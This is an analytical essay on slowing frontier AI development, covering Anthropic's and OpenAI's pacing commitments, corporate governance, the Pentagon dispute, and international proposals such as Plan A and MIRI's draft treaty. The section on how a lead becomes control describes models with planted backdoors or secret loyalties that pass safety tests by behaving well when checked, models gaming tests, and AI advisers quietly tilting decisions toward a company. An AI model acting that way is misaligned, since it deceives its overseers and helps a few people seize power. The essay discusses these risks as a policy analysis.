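In his September essay, Amodei tried to slow AI development before something went badly wrong. He thought a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He was also under pressure from his staff. Days before the essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly".

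Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models, including how the company trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law makes some of this difficult without government support.
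3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take alone. This step also matters for the other two, because somebody has to check that companies keep to any limit they agree on. An evaluator with a badge and a company laptop could see whether the chips set aside for a delayed training run had gone to another one. At OpenAI in August, growth in other work made up for most of the drop in Astra-class training.

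Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But Anthropic lets its evaluators in voluntarily, while bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave.

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He said his company didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. At an earlier staff meeting, he had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Musk and Hassabis also endorsed a slower pace, but without committing xAI or Google DeepMind to anything specific.

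### Have they kept the September promises?

Anthropic seems to have kept its promise. Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work there. It is less clear how much the public will learn from them, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October report. As of early December, there was no public sign that OpenAI had such evaluators.

Companies have so far proposed ways to coordinate but have not agreed on any limits. In October, Altman described to his staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one of them.

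Pachocki's November proposal for common capability limits shows why. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He expects new capabilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. One condition for crossing a limit might be a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

However, models read text in fragments called tokens, and each company splits text differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with errors that add up to 91 on this logarithmic scale. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its model scores 0.70 per token. If the other splits it into 170, its model scores 0.54 and seems far past the limit.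 The companies could fix this by measuring errors per character instead, but they would still have to agree on which text to use and let somebody check the scores.

### What Part 2 adds

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel with an outline for a federal law and a list of things Anthropic was already doing. The law would require companies to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The law would also impose the 60-to-90-day waiting period before companies could use new models in AI research, and it would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

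Lifland supports the requirements for risk assessments, testing and evaluators. He sees "many huge problems" with giving the government the power to block a dangerous model, but agrees that it should have that power because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work.

Anthropic's own measures are more limited. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable ones.

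Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait four to six times as long as fourteen days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much further he would go if his rivals had to follow the same rule.

Unlike the earlier pauses, the six-week delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said no security breach or credible worry about one prompted it. He also announced it while Anthropic could still extend it, which gives rivals a chance to respond. The timing also tests investors' support for the delay. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

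### Has anyone given up a lead?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Alder delayed its next model by six weeks, it would use up most of its two-month lead over Birch. But Anthropic continued its other research, so Lifland expects the delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If he is roughly right, the delay set back Anthropic's release schedule but took away very little of its research lead. Anthropic also spent some of the six weeks protecting the model from theft, which helps it stay ahead.

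Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" many times for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. To work out how much lead Anthropic has lost, an outsider would need to know what it would otherwise have released and when.

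OpenAI may have made a different sacrifice by delaying its stock market listing. In September it said it would wait until at least the following year while it continued its safety work. It could have had other reasons to wait, but outsiders can check a delayed listing more easily than a delayed training run.

Companies have therefore shown that they will stop some training for a few weeks, usually after an incident. None of the four slowdowns is known to have made a company lose its place, so it is unclear whether a company would keep waiting while a rival overtakes it. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone its next model further if necessary. If Anthropic does so after OpenAI or Google has released a better one, that will be the first clear case of a leading developer giving up a lead for safety.

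## Can one developer be trusted with a decisive lead?

A lead is decisive when nobody else can stop the leader from using it however it likes. No company had such a lead in 2026. But a company that stays ahead to do safety work later needs a long lead, and a longer lead makes everyone else more dependent on that company. The AI Futures Project warns that even if the companies align their systems, a tiny group of people, or just one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of that group's options would amount to taking over the world.

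Trusting a company with a decisive lead requires believing that it has good intentions, judges risks correctly, and will still obey laws and keep its promises once nobody can force it to. Any of these beliefs can be wrong even if the others are right.

Suppose a developer called Alder has the lead. Its chief executive might judge risks well and obey the law, but want Alder to run as much of the world as possible. If no law forbids it, he could have Alder's AI assistants favour the company's side whenever people ask them about regulation. Or Alder might mean well and answer to a powerful board, but rely on a safety test that its model has learned to pass whether or not it is safe. The board would see the same result and approve the release. Or Alder might mean well, be right about the danger, and promise to hand control to an elected government once the danger has passed. Ten years later,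 a new chief executive might say that it hasn't passed, and nobody could remove him.

### How a lead becomes control

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly because a coup needs so many people to go along with it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove that obstacle. A few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems, make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, or use obedient AI systems to replace staff and soldiers who might refuse their orders.

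Alder could get exclusive access just by not releasing its best model. If capability doubled every two weeks, even a six-week head start, like the one Anthropic's staff had with Claude Mythos Preview, would put insiders eight times ahead of everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how a company or country with a strong advantage in hacking might break into many military AI systems at once, then disable them or use them to stage a coup.

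A secretly loyal system appears to work normally but serves somebody else. An Alder executive might have a few engineers slip examples into the training data that teach a model this loyalty. The model passes its safety tests because it behaves well when it is being checked. Alder then uses the model to help build its successor, and the model passes the loyalty on. When the army buys the successor to fly its drones, the executive gains a force inside the army without the generals knowing.

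According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), an attacker can already train a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a backdoor, even in the largest model tested. It is much harder to give a model a loyalty to someone that needs no trigger and adapts to new situations. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, but thought that models might develop both in the near future.

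Replacing people with AI systems removes a check that leaders have always faced. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. People who object to their organisation's actions can quit, leak information or refuse to take part. AI systems will do none of these things unless their developers train them to. A government could remove this check openly by training military systems to obey the president rather than the law.

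Alder could also gain control without a coup. It could sell last year's model to the public and use the current one to run its own drug, software and investment firms. Those firms would outcompete any customer using the older model, and Alder could use the profits to buy the chips its rivals needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that companies or countries at the frontier could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet.

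In a scenario by 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex holds three of the nine seats on a council that directs American AI development, and it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. The advisers tilt each decision slightly, so Apex's executives never have to seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that real democracies also now erode more often through leaders who gradually expand their own powers than through classic coups.

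Whether a developer could plausibly seize power depends on how far ahead it gets. People who hold power today will fight to keep it, and rivals only a few months behind can sell similar systems and help the government defend itself. A secret loyalty is more worrying because any company with a popular model could plant one, even without a lead, although a large lead would make it harder for outsiders to detect.

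Governments have long guarded against coups by dividing their armed forces into rival units, and they could similarly buy military AI from several developers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that this works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Three suppliers would offer little protection if they all ran their systems in one company's data centres.

### Why a leader may misjudge the danger

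Commercial pressure can lead a company to take too much risk even if its staff estimate the danger correctly. Suppose releasing a model would earn Alder $10 billion but carry a 2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the release would be bad for the world. But Alder can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $300 billion, its own expected loss is $6 billion, and the release looks profitable. In practice, the staff are also likely to underestimate the danger, because they often own shares.

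Leaders of AI companies are also unusually optimistic about safety. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone are less likely to found a company that builds it and more likely to resign from one. Each resignation over safety leaves the remaining staff a little more confident on average. So if nearly everyone at Alder thinks its plan is safe, that is weaker evidence of safety than the same agreement among outsiders would be.

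A leader can misjudge its rivals too. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

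The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment. The most optimistic person then decides for all of them, so harmful steps become too likely even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives Rotblat as a possible example.

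Suppose five developers could each start a training run that leads to superintelligence. The run's true value to the world is −1 on some scale, so nobody should start it. The developers estimate its value at −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.7 and +0.3. The average estimate is correct, at −1. Four of the five are against going ahead, but the fifth starts the run because its own estimate is positive.

More generally, let each estimate be the true value V plus a random error, and let F(x) be the chance that the error is below x. The chance that at least one of N developers wrongly goes ahead is

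P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single developer gets it wrong 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 29 percent with two developers, 50 percent with four and 58 percent with five.

The next table compares three decision rules for five developers under the same assumptions. The harmful project is worth −1 and the good one +1.

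| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project doesn't go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can start it | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

If everyone has to agree to a plan, the developer most pessimistic about it decides whether it goes ahead. A joint pause that every company must sign has this weakness, because one company that wrongly thinks the pause harmful can block it.

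Developers who can't hold a vote can still be more cautious on their own. In one of the paper's examples, where good and bad projects are equally likely, each of four developers should act only if it estimates the project's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. For a project worth −1, that would cut the chance that any of them mistakenly acts from 50 percent to 9 percent.

In the model, the developers' errors are independent, but real developers hire from one another and read the same research. If they all made the same error, five developers would be no more dangerous than one, but a vote wouldn't help either. It also makes no difference in the model which developer acts. The heads of AI companies would dispute this if each sees himself as the lesser evil. That belief gives the most optimistic company another reason to go ahead and the others a reason to follow it.

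Even a majority vote among developers would probably lean towards building, because it would exclude people who never became developers because they thought building was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take a step only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means to take it.

### Can a company bind itself?

The best-known test of company governance took place in November 2023 at OpenAI, where a non-profit controlled the business and its directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

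The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out, because OpenAI was worth little without its staff. Some people defend the outcome, saying that employees overruled a board that had explained itself badly. Even if they are right, the employees could overrule the board only because OpenAI needed them. If AI systems did most of the research, a chief executive or a board could ignore a walkout, and whoever the AI systems obeyed would win the dispute.

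OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This legal form protects directors who put safety ahead of revenue, but it doesn't require them to do so. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance; the public can't. Anthropic also has a trust whose members hold no shares and can elect a majority of the board. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

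Companies can also publish the values they try to give their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If the training works, an AI workforce could refuse an unlawful order, as soldiers can. But readers can't tell from the document what else went into the training, and Alder could retrain a private copy of its model without the rule. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI users are like shoppers who buy food without ingredient labels and must trust the company that it is healthy. He would like companies to publish their training methods. His second choice would be to give outside auditors access to the underlying records; he ranks this lower because companies or governments might corrupt the auditors.

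Planting a secret loyalty in an AI model would probably take several people, so protecting anyone who reports one is a simple safeguard. A 2025 California law protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer in another department who noticed that a model favoured the chief executive might not be protected. The safeguard also weakens as AI systems replace the staff who might have noticed a secret loyalty.

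Whistleblowing is an example of the lone action that Bostrom and colleagues warn against in their paper on the unilateralist's curse. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends lone action, partly by quoting Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. This defence works well for leaks, because a country can usually recover from a mistaken one, but poorly for building superintelligence, where one mistake could be final. A government can therefore protect employees who speak out alone while forbidding any company to build superintelligence on its own.

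### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government is the obvious body to restrain a company that can't restrain itself, because it has courts, inspectors and police. But a government can also misuse a decisive lead, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon began using special versions of Claude in March 2025, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

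On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk.

The government had a serious argument that a company takes some of an elected president's authority over the armed forces when it decides which lawful uses of its AI to allow. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The argument matters to anyone worried about a company with a decisive lead, because a less scrupulous company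 could use the same veto for worse purposes.

Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. If the second point is right, a promise to use AI lawfully gives citizens little protection.

The government also argued that Anthropic could manipulate its models to undermine the military, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This resembles the fear of secret loyalties. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the fear, if justified, applies to every supplier.

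Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the government's action "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, worried that AI would be totally different in three months. Both remarks appear in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

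Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. By late November the litigation had lasted more than eight months, about as long as the United States' lead over China, without a final ruling.

Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than they might seem from the dispute over them, because they existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude.

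Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, which limited the power of both sides. If Alder had a decisive lead, the government would have no comparable vendor. Either Alder would have a real veto over the army, or the government would use the law to take the system, giving a few officials the exclusive access that people had feared Alder's executives would have.

### Would an international agreement be any safer?

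A verified slowdown would avoid relying on one company, but it would give governments new powers. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would tell chip factories to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check that they did. These two governments could then refuse chips to countries that displeased them. Companies that already had licences would have a strong incentive to lobby for rules that newcomers couldn't afford. Each government might also ignore how the other used AI against its own citizens, as long as the other kept to the agreed limits.

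The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A would spread capability to dozens of companies around the world. These companies would catch up with the frontier because the leaders couldn't race ahead and would have to publish their research. Each country would regulate its own companies, so there would be no single global regulator.

Kokotajlo contrasts this with a secret race that only a few companies survive. If those companies were all in one country, that country could destroy its competitors' projects and would have a pressing reason to do so before its advantage ran out.

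Kokotajlo admits that spreading capability is not enough. A dozen chief executives and three presidents could still form an oligarchy, and public scrutiny alone might not stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. Plan A therefore includes other measures, such as paying citizens a share of the proceeds from AI and giving them honest AI advisers. He also suggests that the United States and China could later agree not to train AI systems to be extremely persuasive. He claims that power would be less concentrated than under the alternatives, above all the default race, but does not claim that it would be less concentrated than today.

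The comparison with a race seems right, but the number of companies is a poor measure of how widely power is spread. If dozens of companies all need chips that the US and Chinese governments control, either government can pressure any of them. The reply would be stronger if a body outside both governments could overturn unfair refusals to supply chips.

Spreading capability also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. In the earlier example, a single developer wrongly went ahead 16 percent of the time. With twenty developers, the chance that at least one would do so is 97 percent. Plan A therefore has to stop all its companies from exceeding the agreed limits. This takes strong enforcement, and the stronger the enforcement, the more it matters who controls it.

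## What would a verified international slowdown limit?

Governments can't measure danger directly, so an agreement to slow AI development has to limit something inspectors can count or test. It could limit the size of training runs, the share of compute that goes to research, the research itself, the number of chips, or what finished models can do.

Two proposals, Plan A and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), work out such limits in detail. The treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence. MIRI is a non-profit whose leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

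### Five things to limit

The size of a training run is fairly easy to define. Developers count the floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, and a large run takes more than 10^24 of them (a one followed by 24 zeros). A cap on size would stop a developer from building a better model just by using more chips for longer. It would not limit gains from better training methods or from letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

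A limit on the share of compute used for research slows experiments as well as big training runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to develop new models. A 5 percent limit would leave 5,000 for that work, and the company could earn money by serving customers with the rest. But if its stock of chips doubled every year, it would have 60,000 research chips again in just over three and a half years. The limit also wouldn't catch research on ideas that take few experiments to test.

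Banning certain research would slow the discovery of better methods. However, such a ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, and on its own it would still let developers use existing methods on more and more chips.

A cap on the total number of chips slows everything that needs them, including useful services, and it doesn't limit improvements in methods. Its main advantage is that a country can't quickly undo it. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their own proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's models.

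A limit on what models can do would target the danger most directly. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so Alder might discover that it had broken the limit only after it had trained a dangerous model. A limit on publicly released models would also miss the models that companies use internally, which are the ones that would drive an intelligence explosion.

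### How Plan A works

Plan A has four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI broadly and keep progress reversible. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, wants to stretch development that might otherwise take a year to perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, this development happens in four stages.

1. In 2029 the United States and China make the deal. Countries declare their computing facilities and halt new training runs, but companies can still run existing models.
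2. In the early 2030s, after long negotiations, companies resume training under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They use these systems to work on alignment.
4. Around 2040 they go on to superintelligence.

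The pause comes at this level because researchers could probably still contain such systems, even if some were misaligned. The same precautions wouldn't contain a superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, once people were very certain that the AI systems were fully aligned, they would give those systems the final say over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons, while human governments kept control of ordinary policy. Building superintelligence would require still stronger evidence, ideally a proof that the alignment method would work on it. The pause could therefore last beyond the 2040 date, until 2100 if necessary. But the plan has no agreed test for "very certain", so the governments would have to judge the evidence when the time came.

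Even at this pace, the world would change very fast. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and countries later agree to cap growth at one doubling a year, using tradable allowances for compute.

Transparency would largely replace a fixed list of banned techniques. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that everybody could see roughly anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and outsiders could run the same experiments. Customers' conversations would stay private, and companies would not publish the files of their best models, because a secret project could use them to start an intelligence explosion. If one government disliked research it saw in another country, the two governments would discuss that research and perhaps agree to ban it.

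In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job. The technique could be worth a great deal of money, but developers rely on studying a model's safety before they release it, and those studies would mean less if the model kept changing. Both governments can see the research, so they would know there is a problem, but China might want to use the technique while the United States wanted to ban it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan proposes no procedure for settling such a dispute. This is a serious gap, because the plan also doesn't settle whether the technique could be used in the meantime.

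Reversibility matters because Plan A lets countries keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion could happen much faster than it would have in 2029.

The AI Futures Project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build its new data centres where the other could easily send troops, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. Each country could also hold a switch that disabled the other's chips. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, Larsen concludes that building so many data centres is wise only if faster progress has large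 benefits, inspectors can reliably check how countries use the chips, and the arrangement for destroying the chips is reliable. No country has tried this, so Forethought's objection stands until somebody shows that the arrangement would work.

### How MIRI's draft treaty works

MIRI's treaty is a version of Plan S, the shutdown. It limits training runs by size.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
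| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes

C = 6 × P × D

operations, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Suppose Alder wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the limit, so the treaty forbids it. If Alder cuts the text to 2 trillion tokens, the run takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and is small enough to be allowed.

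Alder would still have to hand over its code and data for review before starting. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, and Alder could use only methods on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the inspectors' organisation could order a pause. Alder also couldn't avoid the limit by using 2 × 10^23 FLOP to improve an old model, because such improvements are limited to 10^23 FLOP.

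These limits are below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall public files.

The treaty would also require countries to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen H100s running constantly at full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

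Research is the hardest part to police. The treaty bans work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

### Where the two designs differ

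| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What stays permitted | Existing models, research done in public, and new models up to a rising ceiling | Existing models, smaller training runs, and safe specialised systems such as self-driving cars |
| Who regulates | Each country regulates its own companies, and other countries can check | A joint technical body, overseen by a council of the United States and China |
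| Who may join | At first the two countries, and eventually all with major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain | Every country, with council seats for a few |
| How it is meant to end | With superintelligence, once people are very certain it is aligned | With looser limits, after years of success in alignment research |

Both designs give the United States and China most of the power. Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they would have little real say. MIRI's treaty relies more on pressure. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence, and disrupt its project if sanctions failed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules and inspections without formally joining, as it already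 does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

The designs also differ in what happens when the two main governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, either can veto a change, so a deadlock leaves the existing limits in place. This makes the halt hard to loosen by accident, but it also lets one government prolong it for its own reasons. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under Plan A, the governments have to keep agreeing on when to raise the ceiling and which new techniques to allow, so they have many more occasions to disagree.

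The limits in MIRI's draft have no end date and are meant to last for decades if necessary. Possible conditions for lifting them include success in alignment research, wide agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might greatly reduce the risk, but they don't want to count on five years being enough.

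The AI Futures Project thinks a halt on this scale could collapse within about a decade, so it wants to use the time to get help from better AI systems. It recommends Plan S if the deal looks stable and more capable AI looks dangerous or unhelpful for safety research, and Plan A if the reverse is true. These criteria are reasonable, but they can favor different plans. If the deal is fragile and more capable AI is also dangerous, the deal could collapse during a long wait, but building more capable AI sooner could cause an accident.

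### What one country could do first

A government could start with its own companies while it tried to get an international deal. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, Lifland and four colleagues describe four options for the United States:

1. A temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. They couldn't train frontier models, though they could stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.
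2. A fixed division of compute. At least 70 percent would go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, leaving 5 percent for anything else.
3. A delay on using new models for AI research. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

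They would start with the pause, then choose either the division of compute or the nine-month delay, and move to the limit on risk when the assessors were ready. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggested a simpler division, with 80 percent of compute for customers and 20 percent for research.

The publication rule in the second option would discourage developers from disguising capability work as safety work. A regulator would struggle to tell the two apart, because safety research often makes models more capable too. If Alder had to publish the code and results, Birch would get the benefit of computing that Alder had paid for, so Alder would gain little from the disguise. But if the rule required too much openness, Alder might keep its best models and methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a 5 percent minimum for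 safety, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum as it learned what worked. It assumes in its modelling that even published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

Companies could also get around the 70 percent rule by having a customer generate training data for them. To prevent this, the rules would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and auditors inside each company would check how it used its chips. Before imposing any limits, the government could test the auditing by having companies disclose how they divided their compute and letting the auditors verify the figures. An international agreement could build on this, although China would probably want stronger proof than the word of auditors chosen by Washington.

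The nine-month delay is far longer than the 14-day delay Anthropic is trying voluntarily. It would matter most if AI progress became very fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. The delay would also make it harder for a misaligned new model to sabotage research on its successor. By contrast, a fixed division of compute would provide most of its extra time early, when models are less capable and extra time is less useful.

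A limit on risk would let a safer company move faster, but it would depend on the assessors' judgment. The AI Futures Project suggests a maximum risk of roughly 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for a year and a half, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The group calls this threshold "enormously high" and suggests it only because the United States could not slow down much more alone without falling behind China. A government could also pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, a realistic worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A rule about shares of compute is cruder but harder to abuse.

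All of these steps could gain only limited time. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Its members agree that strict limits should start by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but all want to start moderate trials immediately.

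### Do better algorithms defeat the limits?

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If a capability takes C operations today, after t years it takes

C/3^t.

At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Alder could then train it on 16 chips in about a week without asking anyone. Scher and colleagues chose the limit with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind, and it has already weakened. If the trend has continued, a 10^24 FLOP run in December 2026 can produce a model as capable as one from a run more than four times as large in August 2025.

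The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that immoral and perhaps impossible, so they also want to restrict the research. The restrictions wouldn't have to work perfectly. If they cut the yearly improvement from threefold to a hypothetical 1.3-fold, the same hundredfold drop would take about 17.5 years instead of four.

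A sudden discovery would be more dangerous because governments would have little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A reply in the discussion of *introduction for and reactions to plan a* argues that there have been few sudden advances that work with far less compute than frontier models use. Such an advance may therefore be unlikely in any one year, but the chance of one grows over a halt that lasts decades.

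Plan A allows algorithms to improve but requires companies to publish them. Governments would then know which methods existed and could adjust the ceiling based on what models could do rather than how much compute went into them. But anyone running a secret project could read the same papers. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the deal would stop working once a university-sized computer could train a dangerous model, and gives this as a reason to finish within a decade or two.

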